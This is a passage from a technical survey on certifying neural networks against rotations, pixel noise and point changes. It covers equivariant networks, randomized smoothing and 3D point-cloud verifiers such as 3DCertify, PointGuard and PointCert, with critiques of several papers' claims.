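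The size of C matters as much as the h². Each layer multiplies C by a factor that depends on the number of channels, the filter size and the largest filter value. If every factor were 2, ten layers would multiply the bound by 1,024. C also grows with the second derivative of the image's brightness. Where an image goes from black to white within one pixel, that derivative is about 1/h², which cancels the h². Tan and colleagues call their conditions easy to satisfy because the conditions only require finite derivatives, but a finite bound can still be far too large to be useful.

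If each logit of a classifier provably changes by at most δ under every transformation in the threat model, the correct class's lead can shrink by at most 2δ. Any image with a lead of more than 2δ is therefore certified. With δ = 0.3, the lead must exceed 0.6.

For this to work, δ has to come from the constants of the trained network, not from measured errors. The bound must also cover every angle in the threat model. The theorem covers only rotations in the network's group, such as multiples of 45° for a network with eight orientations, so the angles in between need a further argument, such as the Lipschitz bounds that DeepG uses. The bound must also apply to the rotated image that the software produces. Tan and colleagues instead compare with a smooth scene that is rotated before it is sampled into pixels.

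Tan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Network Equivariance with Data Symmetry*, prove a related result for programs that remove noise or blur. They show that the equivariance error of the best possible program depends on the pixel spacing and on how far the dataset departs from symmetry. The result applies to a real network only if we assume that training finds this best program, so it can guide the network's design but can't certify the trained network.

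### Noise and symmetry together

A certificate for small noise becomes stronger when the network is also equivariant. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) begins with tasks whose right answer transforms along with the input. If a drone's camera turns, for instance, the predicted path of a person in the footage should turn with it, so a constant prediction would be wrong.

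They measure the distance between two inputs after lining them up as well as the group allows:

d̂(x, x′) = min over g of d(x, g·x′)

where d is an ordinary distance such as ℓ₂ and g·x′ is x′ transformed by g. The attacker may make any change x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and then apply any member of the group. A prediction f(x) counts as robust if

d_out(f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x′)) ≤ δ

for every such x′ and g. The g⁻¹ undoes the transformation in the output before the comparison, and d_out measures the remaining difference. For a class label, g⁻¹ has no effect, and δ = 0 means that the label stays the same.

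If f is equivariant, then g⁻¹·f(g·x′) = g⁻¹·g·f(x′) = f(x′), so the condition no longer depends on g and reduces to ordinary robustness to changes of size ε. Therefore, if the group's action leaves the distance d unchanged, any certificate for an equivariant network in d is also a certificate in the distance d̂, with no extra work.

In the 3 × 3 example, the picture and its quarter-turned version are √10, or about 3.2, apart in ℓ₂ distance. If an invariant network has a certificate for radius 0.5 around the original, the certificate also covers radius 0.5 around each of the other three poses. An ordinary network would need a certified radius of at least √10 around the original to cover the quarter-turned version.

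Randomized smoothing can supply the ordinary certificate, but only if it preserves the symmetry. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that it does when the noise and the method of combining the outputs are also equivariant. Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every pixel meets this condition for quarter turns because rearranging the pixels doesn't change its distribution, but noise that is stronger on the left half of the image would not.

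They applied this to a network that predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms, which should rotate with the molecule. Here the group includes every rotation in space, and no pixel grid interferes. The guaranteed limits on the change in the forces were 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's average error. But these limits hold only if the atoms' positions change by at most 2 femtometres, some 50,000 times less than the length of a typical chemical bond, so the guarantee for noise is very narrow even though the guarantee for rotation is complete.

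Schuchardt and colleagues note three limits of this approach: the user has to know in advance which symmetry the task has, interpolation can break a network's equivariance on images, and vision transformers without built-in rotation symmetry are sometimes more accurate.

### Can larger models certify orbits too?

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action, such as a robot arm pushing a block. In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) argues that making such a model larger lowers its average error but gives no guarantee for a specific new situation, while building in symmetry (equivariance) guarantees the same error over a whole orbit, the set of situations related by that symmetry.

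The model has an encoder, which turns the scene into a list of numbers, and a predictor, which updates that list for each action. Wang's theorem has four conditions:

1. The encoder is equivariant.
2. The predictor is equivariant.
3. The real scene has the same symmetry, so that pushing a turned block in the turned direction gives the turned result.
4. The transformation of the list of numbers preserves distances.

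Transforming the scene then transforms the prediction and the true outcome in the same way, so the error, or distance between them, stays the same. If the conditions hold for a few basic symmetries, they hold for every sequence of them. In one test, Wang found that the error was the same to machine precision for all 64 combinations of six basic symmetries.

Wang stresses that the theorem keeps the error constant but does not make it small, so a prediction that is 10 cm off in one pose is 10 cm off in all of them. The third condition is also about the world, so no architecture can enforce it, and a table that slopes to one side breaks it.

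A second result is that only equivariant predictors have this property. Suppose a predictor has the same error at a state and at its turned version, whatever equivariant process it is predicting. Such a process could send the state to any point c. The prediction for the original state and the prediction for the turned state, once turned back, must then be equally far from every possible c, so they must be the same point.

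The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the claim suggests, because it requires constant error for every possible equivariant process and a user needs it for only one. Averaging over the group also makes an unconstrained network of any size exactly equivariant. In Wang's own experiment with camera images, frame averaging gave the exact guarantee with the same accuracy as an ordinary convolutional network. When an orbit has only 64 members, a user can also run a large model on all of them. Wang accepts that a model without built-in symmetry may learn the property, but a user then has to verify it separately.

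An unconstrained network comes with no advance guarantee for situations nobody has checked. In Wang's experiments on a simulated robot-pushing task, an unconstrained network seven times larger than the equivariant one was competitive at the orientations it had trained on, but its error was orders of magnitude higher at others. The equivariant network's error was the same at every orientation. These experiments were small, run on one or two graphics cards, and Wang describes them as proof of principle.

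Training on transformed examples reduced the equivariance defect of another of Wang's models to about 10⁻⁴. In a chaotic system, even that is a problem, because a defect of size ε can grow to ε·e^(λT) after T steps. With λ = 0.5, a defect of 10⁻⁴ reaches 0.1 after about 14 steps, while a defect of exactly zero stays zero. An image classifier runs only once per picture, so approximate symmetry may be enough if the defect is provably smaller than half the correct class's lead.

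## How are 3D point cloud models certified?

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D points that describes an object or scene, such as the output of a laser scanner on a self-driving car. Most research on certifying point cloud models uses ModelNet40, a benchmark of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 classes such as chairs and aeroplanes.

An attacker can rotate or bend the whole cloud, move every point slightly, or add, delete and move a few points at will. Defences without a proof of robustness have also done poorly on point clouds. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) tested the leading defences of the time with attacks designed around them and concluded that none provided true robustness.

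### How PointNet combines the points

Most certification methods for point clouds use PointNet, which Charles Qi and colleagues introduced in 2017. It applies the same small network h to every point separately, which gives a list of features for each point. It then takes the largest value of each feature over all the points, and a second network γ turns these maxima into class scores:

scores = γ(max(h(p₁), h(p₂), …, h(pₙ)))

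The result doesn't depend on the order of the points, which suits an unordered set.

Suppose h gives only two features, and four points have the features (5, 1), (2, 4), (3, 3) and (0, 2). The second network receives the maximum of each feature, (5, 4). An attacker could delete the last two points without changing this result, but adding a single point with the features (9, 9) would replace both maxima. Taking a maximum can therefore let one point decide the output, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding or modifying just one point out of 10,000 can substantially reduce the accuracy of an undefended model.

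### Rotation without resampling

Software rotates a point cloud by multiplying the coordinates of each point by a 3 × 3 matrix. A point cloud has no pixel grid, so nothing needs interpolation, and two rotations in a row equal a single rotation. The argument that an invariant network gives one answer for a whole orbit therefore holds for every rotation in space, whereas on pixel images it holds only for quarter turns.

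A simple way to build such a network is to describe the points by quantities that rotation doesn't change. RIConv, which Zhiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, finds a reference point's nearest neighbours and their centre. It then describes each neighbour by distances and angles in the triangle that the neighbour forms with the reference point and the centre.

For example, let the centre be at (0, 0, 0), the reference point at (1, 0, 0) and a neighbour at (1, 2, 0). The neighbour is 2 units from the reference point, and the angle at the reference point is 90°. A rotation by 45° about the vertical axis moves the reference point to (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the neighbour to (−0.71, 2.12, 0). The distance is still 2 and the angle is still 90°. Since the later layers receive only such distances and angles, their output is the same for every rotation, whatever their weights are.

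The only error comes from rounding, which could matter if it changed which of two almost equally distant points counted as a neighbour. Distances and unsigned angles are also the same for an object and its mirror image, so these features can't distinguish a left shoe from a right one.

This guarantee covers rotating the coordinates of a recorded point cloud, but not turning the object and scanning it again. A scanner records only the surfaces facing it, so the second scan would contain different points.

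### 3DCertify: bounds on rotated coordinates

An ordinary PointNet takes point coordinates as input, and rotation changes them, so certifying the network against rotation requires bounds on the rotated coordinates. Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, presented 3DCertify, the first verifier for such networks. Like DeepG for images, it bounds each transformed value above and below by linear functions of the angle, then passes these bounds to a network verifier.

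The curves are easier to enclose than those of pixels. A rotation by θ about the vertical axis moves a point's first coordinate from x to

x′ = x·cos θ − y·sin θ

This function is smooth, with none of the sharp corners in a pixel's brightness curve. 3DCertify can therefore use a Taylor approximation, which replaces the curve with its tangent at the middle of the range and bounds the remainder. For a range centred on 0, this gives

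x′ = x − y·θ + r, with r = ½·θ²·(−x·cos ξ + y·sin ξ)

where θ is in radians and ξ is some unknown angle between 0 and θ. Putting the whole range in place of θ and ξ gives a lower and an upper limit for r. The tangent plus these limits gives the two lines, with no sampling or optimization.

For a point with x = y = 1, r lies between −2.47 and 1.23 over a range of ±90°. This is too wide to be useful, because the true coordinate never exceeds 1.42 in absolute value. Over ±1°, r lies between −0.00016 and 0.000003. Lorenz and colleagues therefore split rotations into pieces 2° wide, as image verifiers do.

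They also extended DeepG to point clouds and got almost the same certified shares. Computing the Taylor bounds for a combination of twisting, tapering and rotation took 65 milliseconds, compared with 65 seconds for DeepG.

### Bounding a maximum over many points

The maximum in PointNet is harder to bound than the rotation, because it may run over thousands of values. DeepPoly, an earlier verifier, uses the highest upper limit among the inputs as a constant upper bound. Suppose a maximum has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly then bounds the maximum by

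x₂ ≤ max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 1

which no longer records that the maximum is small when x₂ is small. 3DCertify considers both cases, x₁ larger and x₂ larger, and computes the smallest convex shape that contains them. From the sides of this shape it picks the upper line

max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 0.25 + 0.75·x₂

At every value of x₂, the gap between the lower and upper limits is a quarter of what it was. The computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify takes the maximum over groups of at most ten values, then over the results, and so on.

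The new bound helps most with large clouds. For rotations of ±3° without splitting, it raised the certified share from 91.3% to 93.5% with 64 points per object and from 51.1% to 66.7% with 256 points. With 1,024 points, the share rose from 28.1% but was still only 37.1%.

With 64 points and 2° pieces, the certified shares were:

| Rotation about | Range for each axis | Pieces to check | Plain intervals | 3DCertify |
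|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vertical axis | ±20° | 20 | 70.7% | 96.7% |
| The vertical axis | ±60° | 60 | 54.3% | 95.7% |
| Two axes | ±5° | 25 | 6.5% | 89.1% |
| Two axes | ±10° | 100 | 3.3% | 73.9% |
| Three axes | ±2° | 8 | 1.1% | 69.6% |
| Three axes | ±5° | 125 | 0% | 58.7% |

These percentages are shares of the objects that the network classifies correctly among 100 test objects. The paper gives the three-axis range as ±3° in its text, but its table reports ±2° and ±5°. The network was trained on objects rotated randomly about the vertical axis, which probably explains why rotations about that axis are so much easier to certify. Lorenz and colleagues also cite an attack by Yue Zhao and colleagues that succeeded 95% of the time with three-axis rotations of at most 2.81°. For rotations up to that size, no sound verifier could certify more than about 5% of objects on the attacked network.

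3DCertify covers only PointNets without T-Nets, small subnetworks that predict a matrix for realigning the whole point cloud. T-Nets improve accuracy, but verifiers based on linear bounds can't yet handle them efficiently.

### TPC: smoothing over transformations

Randomized smoothing does not require bounding a maximum, since it needs only the network's labels. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) divides 3D transformations into three types, according to what happens when the defender applies a random transformation after the attacker's.

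**Additive transformations** are those whose parameters add when one follows another, as the angles of two rotations about the same axis do. Shearing and twisting along a fixed axis are also additive, where twisting turns each point by an angle proportional to its height. The defender can classify the point cloud under random values of the parameter and take a vote. The smoothing formula for Gaussian noise then applies directly, because transforming the points requires no interpolation. If the random angles have a standard deviation of 141° and the vote is 90% to 10%, the guarantee covers every rotation about the axis.

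**Composable transformations**, such as rotations about different axes, combine into another transformation of the same kind, but not by adding their parameters. A 10° turn about one axis followed by a 10° turn about a perpendicular axis equals a single turn of about 14.1° about a third axis. The attacker's rotation therefore distorts the distribution of the defender's random rotations in a complicated way. For these rotations, Chu and colleagues instead add noise to the coordinates and certify a dense set of sample rotations, as Li and colleagues did for rotated images.

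**Indirectly composable transformations** don't combine into the same kind at all. Tapering scales a point's horizontal coordinates by 1 + θz, where z is its height. Two tapers in a row scale them by

(1 + αz)·(1 + βz) = 1 + (α + β)·z + αβ·z²

and the last term means that the result is not a taper. Chu and colleagues again use samples and noise on the coordinates. Suppose the tapers range from −R to R and M + 1 evenly spaced samples cover them. Every taper is then within R/M of a sample. Inside a ball of radius 1, a point's height times its horizontal distance from the axis is at most ½, so no point moves more than R/(2M). For N points, the total ℓ₂ distance is at most

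R·√N/(2M)

With R = 0.5, 64 points and M = 100, this distance is 0.02, and the certificate requires the noise to tolerate at least that distance at every sample.

The following certified accuracies are for ModelNet40 objects with 64 points. The last column shows 3DCertify's results with its extended version of DeepG, which Chu and colleagues converted into shares of all test objects:

| Transformation | Range | TPC | 3DCertify |
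|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical axis | ±60° | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| Rotation about the vertical axis | ±180° | 81.3% | – |
| Rotation about three axes | ±5° each | 69.2% | 49.6% |
| Rotation about any axis | up to 10° | 69.2% | – |
| Rotation about any axis | up to 15° | 55.5% | – |
| Twist | ±20° | 83.8% | 20.3% |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 76.5% | 23.9% |

The twist and taper rows exaggerate the difference, because 3DCertify's results for them apparently don't use splitting. They come from a table that gives 8.7% for three-axis rotations of only ±1.5°, while 3DCertify reached 58.7% at ±5° with splitting. Splitting would probably improve the twist result too, since twisting has just one parameter to split.

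TPC's advantage is clearer for large clouds. For rotations of ±3° about the vertical axis with 1,024 points, it certified 90.5%, compared with 32.3% for 3DCertify without splitting. More points make the classifier more accurate, but they also loosen the bounds because the maximum is taken over more values.

However, because TPC uses smoothing, its certificates hold only with 99.9% confidence, and it must run the network many times for each object. 3DCertify avoids both drawbacks.

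3DeformRS, which Juan Pérez and colleagues published in 2022, also smooths over the parameters of deformations such as rotation and twisting, and its guarantee is probabilistic too.

### PointGuard: votes over random subsets

The certificates for rotation and twisting assume that the attacker neither adds nor removes points. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) was the first defence with a guarantee against added, deleted and modified points. It draws many random subsets of k points from the cloud, classifies each, and returns the most common label. If k is small, a few altered points appear in only a few subsets.

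Let n be the number of points, t the number the attacker changes, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k points from n. A random subset avoids all t changed points with probability

q = C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)

The lead is the winning label's share of the subsets minus the strongest rival's share. What it must exceed depends on the attack:

- **Modified points.** The attacker controls the labels of a share 1 − q of the subsets and can move them all from the winner to the rival. The lead must exceed 2(1 − q).
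- **Deleted points.** The subsets with deleted points disappear. At worst they had all voted for the winner, but the rival gains nothing, so the lead must exceed 1 − q.
- **Added points.** All the old subsets are still possible, but new ones appear, and all of these may vote for the rival. The lead must exceed C(n + t, k)/C(n, k) − 1.

Liu and colleagues use 2,048 points and k = 16. The formulas then require these leads:

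| Points changed | Modified | Added | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 8% | 8% |
| 30 | 42% | 26% | 21% |
| 100 | Impossible | Impossible | 55% |

PointGuard can't classify every possible subset of points, so it estimates each class's share of the votes from 10,000 random subsets and accepts a 0.01% chance of error per object. With 30 modified points, it certified 69.7% of ModelNet40, while an attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended PointNet to 0%. With 50, 100 and 150 deleted points, it certified 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5%. DUP-Net, an uncertified defence that removes outlying points, kept 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% accuracy under an actual deletion attack, only about three to four percentage points above PointGuard's certified accuracy.

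Liu and colleagues also report 0% for ordinary randomized smoothing with 30 modified points, but that result was inevitable. Smoothing certifies predictions only against changes within a limited ℓ₂ distance, and they allow a modified point to move up to 2√3, or about 3.46. At their noise level of 0.5, certifying robustness to even one such move would require the classifier to return a different label on at most about two in a trillion noisy copies, which no realistic number of samples can establish.

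### PointCert: votes over hashed groups

PointCert assigns each point to exactly one of m groups without using randomness. It writes the point's coordinates as a string and applies MD5, a hash function that turns any string into a large, random-looking number. The remainder after dividing this number by m gives the point's group. A classifier labels each nonempty group, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

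Adding or deleting a point changes one group. Modifying a point may change two, because the new coordinates usually have a different hash, so the point leaves one group and joins another. Let τ be 1 for added or deleted points and 2 for modified ones. Then t points change at most τt groups. As in de-randomized smoothing, the lead must be at least twice the number of votes the attacker can change:

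winner's votes − rival's votes ≥ 2τt

A prediction that wins by 300 votes to 80 tolerates up to 110 added or deleted points, but only 55 modified ones. If ties go to the rival, the lead must be one vote larger to tolerate the same number.

With the default of 400 groups, the required leads are:

| Points changed | Added or deleted | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 | 200 | 400 |
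| 200 | 400 | Impossible |

On ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points, Zhang and colleagues report 79% certified accuracy when the attacker may add, delete or modify 50 points in any combination. Certifying a prediction against this attack requires a lead of 200 votes among the groups, for instance 300 to 100. Certified accuracy is zero beyond 100 modified points, because even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the prediction. With more groups, the defence tolerates more changed points, but each group has fewer points and the classifier makes more mistakes.

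Each of the 400 groups has only about 25 points, so a network trained on whole clouds does badly on them. Zhang and colleagues got the best results by training the classifier on such groups. A customer who can't retrain the classifier can instead use a second network to fill in the missing points before classification. That gave lower certified accuracy than retraining, but higher than using the classifier unchanged. Classifying all the groups takes about half a second per object.

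The paper also reports 0% for PointGuard against 50 changed points, but this depends on the subset size, k. The paper sets k to 256 so that both defences have similar accuracy without an attack. At that size, 73% of the subsets contain at least one of the 50 changed points, so the required lead would be 145%, which is impossible. With k = 16, the required lead would be only 15%. PointGuard certified 69.7% when it needed a lead of 42%, so it could probably certify a similar share with k = 16. The paper confirms that small subsets tolerate more changed points, but found that they have much lower accuracy without an attack.

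Fixing PointGuard's random choices to make it deterministic doesn't work well, because one added point could then be in every subset. In PointCert, an added point can be in only one group.

PointCert's guarantee also depends on hashing the points before the usual step of centring the cloud at the origin and scaling it to fit a unit ball. If that step came first, one distant added point would shift every coordinate and therefore change the group of almost every point.

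### Small movements of every point

PointGuard and PointCert certify predictions against changes to a limited number of points, however far those points move. If measurement noise shifts every point by even a thousandth of the object's size, all the points count as modified and neither method provides a guarantee.

Smoothing can certify a model against movement of the points. In TPC's tests, adding Gaussian noise to the coordinates gave 77.3% certified accuracy on clouds of 256 points, for any movement with a total ℓ₂ distance of up to 0.1. If all the points move equally far, each can move about 0.006, in objects scaled to a radius of 1.

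*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) had already applied this type of noise to part segmentation, in which the network labels each point, for example as the wing or tail of an aeroplane. When every point is certified separately, the chances of error add up. If each of 1,000 certificates has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could approach 100%. The method corrects for this and abstains on points whose most common label gets less than a chosen share of the votes. With noise of 0.5 and a minimum share of 75%, the certified radius for all the remaining points is 0.34.

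3DCertify gives deterministic guarantees against changes of up to 0.01 in each coordinate. With an ordinarily trained PointNet, it certified none of the objects. After training with interval bound propagation on 2,048 points, the network was 77.4% accurate, and 3DCertify certified 94.9% of its correct answers, or about 73% of all objects.

A newer proposal, from November 2025, replaces noise with votes. Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, call it FreqCert. It works as follows:

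1. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer points.
2. From these links, it computes 128 patterns over the cloud, ordered from those that vary slowly across the object to those that vary quickly. They play the role of low and high frequencies in sound.
3. It finds each point's dominant frequency, which is the pattern with the largest squared value at that point.
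4. It divides the frequencies into 32 bands and draws a slice of 128 points for each band, favouring points whose dominant frequency is near the middle of the band.
5. A classifier labels each slice, and the majority label wins.

Zhou and colleagues report certificates for ℓ₂ distances up to about 0.12, while their randomized smoothing baseline certified nothing beyond 0.02. But their proof doesn't establish these certificates, because it limits only how many points can move to another slice. An attacker who slightly moves every point changes the coordinates in all 32 slices, which can change the classifier's label for a slice even if the slice still contains the same points.

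The certified radius also does not depend on the vote margin. The proof lets up to 15 of the 32 slices change their labels, which cannot reverse a unanimous vote. But if the vote was 17 to 15, two changes are enough to reverse it.

The algebra also contains errors. One step requires 2x + x² to be less than x/2, which is false for every positive x. The final radius is also 64 times larger than the condition for individual points allows. FreqCert's reported certified accuracy is therefore not a lower bound on its accuracy under attack. It kept over 70% accuracy at a distance of 1.0 under the attacks that Zhou and colleagues tried, but stronger attacks might reduce it further.

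TPC and the segmentation method by Fischer and colleagues both came before FreqCert, which Zhou and colleagues call the first certification framework for continuous ℓ₂ changes to point clouds. The smoothing baseline was also weak because its noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, which is half the radius of the object and hides most of its shape. TPC's result at distance 0.1 shows that smoothing can do much better.

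### Rotations combined with changed points

None of these methods has been certified against an attacker who rotates the cloud and also adds a few points. The rotation certificates of 3DCertify and TPC apply only if the points are the same before and after the rotation, so a single added point invalidates them. RIConv's features stay the same under rotation, but an added point can become a neighbour of existing points and move the centre of their neighbourhood.

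PointCert fails for a different reason. Rotating a cloud changes the coordinates of nearly every point and therefore their hashes, so the classifier receives 400 entirely different groups. A rotation-invariant classifier wouldn't solve this, because each group would contain different points rather than the same points rotated.

PointGuard chooses its subsets without using the coordinates. If its classifier were exactly rotation-invariant, rotating the cloud would not change the label of any subset, and the guarantee for t changed points would also hold after any rotation. Schuchardt and colleagues showed that an invariant model's ℓ₂ certificate against small point movements also covers every rotated version of the cloud, because rotation preserves ℓ₂ distances.

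## Does a guarantee against one change protect against another?

Certificates for images, like those for point clouds, give no protection against changes that the proof didn't allow for. PatchCleanser's proof relies on a mask that hides everything the attacker altered, and no mask hides faint noise spread over the whole picture.

Suppose each pixel in a row of six has 1 dog point and 0.9 fox points, and each mask covers two neighbouring pixels. "Dog" wins under every mask and every pair of masks, so the picture has a certificate against any two-pixel patch. If an attacker adds 0.2 fox points to every pixel, "fox" wins under every mask, so the first-round labels agree and PatchCleanser returns "fox".

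Symmetry doesn't protect a network against noise either. The quarter-turn network in the earlier 3 × 3 example recognises a shape when its largest feature is above 2.5, and that feature is 3 in all four poses. Lowering the two pixels behind it by 0.3 each reduces it to 2.4, so the network no longer recognises the shape in any pose.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, point out that rotating an image doesn't change the size of the noise on it. If noise fools any rotation-invariant classifier in one pose, the same noise, rotated with the image, therefore fools it in the others. Invariance extends a weakness to every pose, just as it extends a certificate.

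### Valid certificates for wrong labels

An attacker can leave an ℓp ball without making an obvious change to the picture. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, used this against classifiers that issue a certificate with each label. Their Shadow Attack looks for a change δ to the picture x that maximises

L(x + δ) − λ₁·C(δ) − λ₂·TV(δ) − λ₃·D(δ)

L is high when the classifier gives a wrong label with a strong certificate. The penalty C grows with the average change in each colour channel, TV with the differences between neighbouring pixels, and D with the differences between the red, green and blue changes. The weights λ balance these terms. The resulting change is a smooth lightening or darkening, like a shadow, that can be much larger than the certified radius.

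Against randomized smoothing, the attack optimizes the average over 400 noisy copies of a picture, because most copies must get the same wrong label for it to succeed. On CIFAR-10 with a noise level of 0.5, the certified radius averaged 0.65 for the attacked pictures and 0.47 for the originals. On ImageNet, the attacked pictures had a larger average radius only at the lowest noise level, although Ghiasi and colleagues describe the radii as larger on average for attacked pictures. At 0.5, the attacked pictures averaged 0.38 and the originals 0.61. The ImageNet attack tried only ten wrong classes per picture to save time, which may have weakened it.

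They also attacked CROWN-IBP, a training method based on interval bound propagation, on CIFAR-10. Simply looking for a wrong label produced weak certificates, so the attack used the loss from IBP training, which rewards tight bounds. The table gives averages over each group of networks:

| Certified ℓ∞ change | Networks | Original pictures: right label with a certificate | Attacked pictures: wrong label with a certificate |
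|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

The networks therefore certified wrong labels on attacked pictures more often than right labels on the originals. (The paper's text puts the attack's success at 2/255 at roughly 15%, which doesn't match its table.)

As Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, the certificates are still technically correct. Each one proves that every picture within its certified radius of the attacked picture gets the same label, and the original picture lies outside that radius. Certified accuracy is unaffected, because researchers compute it on unaltered, labelled pictures. The attack shows that an operator can't treat a certificate on an incoming picture as evidence that the label is right. The same is true of MRCert's certificates, which cover only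 changes within one patch.

### Does symmetry make a network harder to attack?

Equivariant layers clearly help against the changes they are built for. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* reported in 2018 that a ResNet with group convolutions was far less vulnerable than an ordinary ResNet to rotation and shift attacks, but only marginally less vulnerable to attacks that distort the image locally.

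In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) claim that equivariance also protects against small pixel changes. They replaced the first layer of a small convolutional network with parallel branches: an ordinary one, one equivariant to quarter turns and, in some versions, one for changes of scale. They trained the networks without attacked pictures, then attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts the pixels in many small steps within an ℓ∞ ball.

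On CIFAR-100 with changes of up to 0.01 per colour value, the ordinary network had 2.5% accuracy, the version with a rotation branch 24.7%, and the version with both extra branches 29.6%. At 0.04, the best of them had 6.0%. On CIFAR-10, a ten-layer network made entirely of rotation-equivariant layers had 65.0% accuracy at 0.01 and 37.8% at 0.05, while an ordinary network trained on adversarial images had 67.0% and 42.1%.

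PGD follows gradients, and a gradient attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Such high accuracy without adversarial training would be remarkable if it reflected real robustness.

The advantage also depended on the design. On CIFAR-10 images with added blur, fog and other corruptions, the ordinary network averaged 7.3% accuracy under attacks of size 0.01. The version with only a rotation branch reached 13.6%, but the other three equivariant designs scored about 3%, including the one with both extra branches, which had done best on uncorrupted images.

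The paper's theory is weaker than its claim of "tighter certified robustness bounds". Its main theorem shows that the gradient of the correct class's margin has the same size in every pose, which would also be true of a network that was equally fragile in every pose. A second theorem shows that the gradient varies little along the orbit, but, as noted in the proof, symmetry does not limit how it varies in other directions. The orbit under quarter turns is only four separate images, so all small noise lies in those other directions.

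### Why a CLEVER score is not a certificate

Wang and colleagues express their bounds through CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. If a class leads by g, and its lead can't change faster than L per unit of distance anywhere near the picture, no change smaller than

g/L

can reverse the lead. This reasoning is sound if L is a true upper limit. CLEVER instead estimates L by computing gradients at sampled points and extrapolating to the largest value with statistics for extremes.

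For example, suppose the lead is 2 and the estimate of L is 4, which gives a radius of 0.5. If the gradient reaches 10 in a small region that the samples missed, the guaranteed radius is only 0.2, and an attack of size 0.3 might succeed. DeepG also samples, but then uses a proven Lipschitz limit to cover the gaps between samples. CLEVER has no such step, so its scores can help compare networks but can't certify a picture.

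### Evidence that invariance costs robustness

In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) reach the opposite conclusion from Wang and colleagues. They start with a task that has only two pictures. One shows a white dot on a grey background and the other a black dot in the same place. Grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1.

An ordinary linear classifier can look at the dot's position, so an attacker has to erase the dot, an ℓ₂ distance of 1. A linear classifier that must give the same answer wherever the dot is can't do this. Singla and colleagues prove that it can use only the sum of all the pixels, which is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. In a picture with d pixels, subtracting 1/d from each brings the sum to 0, and the distance is

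√d · (1/d) = 1/√d

For a 28 × 28 picture, each pixel changes by 0.0013 and the distance is 0.036. The attacked picture still looks like a white dot. Under certain assumptions, very wide convolutional networks learn the same rule, and the real networks trained in the study followed the 1/√d prediction.

Singla and colleagues' clearest experiment on real data used handwritten digits and a network with one layer of 28 × 28 filters. Padding the picture lets the filters slide further, which makes the network more invariant to shifts. After a random shift, the network gave the same label 18% of the time without padding and 98% of the time with full padding. The more invariant versions were less robust to PGD attacks. On ImageNet, AlexNet was also less invariant to shifts and more robust than newer networks, but those networks differ in many other ways.

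They also found a case where invariance helps. On artificial data made of waves, with 50 examples per class, an attacker had to move the input about twice as far to fool the shift-invariant network as to fool a fully connected one (0.27 against 0.13). With random patterns, the shift-invariant network was easier to fool (0.03 against 0.11). A shifted wave is still a combination of the same sine and cosine, but the shifted copies of a random pattern point in many new directions and can come close to the other class. The effect of invariance on noise robustness therefore depends on the data, which may partly explain why the two papers disagree.

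The two studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues changed the layers, while Kamath and colleagues mainly changed the training. Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary and group-convolution networks on randomly rotated pictures, raising the maximum angle from 30° to 180° in steps of 30°. As the range widened, the networks' predictions stayed the same under more rotations, but PGD changed more of them. Training on larger pixel attacks made the predictions more stable under PGD and less stable under rotation.

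Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for an artificial task. One feature gives the right answer with probability p and stays in place under rotation, while many others give faint hints that small noise can reverse. If a classifier has accuracy 1 − η under noise attacks, its accuracy on randomly rotated inputs is at most

η·p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.9, a classifier with 95% accuracy under noise can have at most 45% accuracy under rotation. But a classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 90% on both, so the theorem only rules out exceeding 90% on both at once. In practice, Kamath and colleagues got a better balance by applying noise attacks to rotated pictures and gradually increasing both the noise and the rotation. When they trained for one threat and then the other, the network lost its robustness to the first.

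*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that a similar conflict exists when an attacker chooses the shift. A shift of up to 3 pixels each way can move the reliable feature to any of 49 positions. A classifier can resist this by ignoring all 49 positions, but then it has to rely on the weakly predictive features.

### When the right answer changes too

A classifier can also be too invariant within its own threat model. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues examined a network with 87% certified accuracy on handwritten digits for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. Within that limit, they altered digits until people read them as different ones, for example by moving an image towards the most similar training image of another digit.

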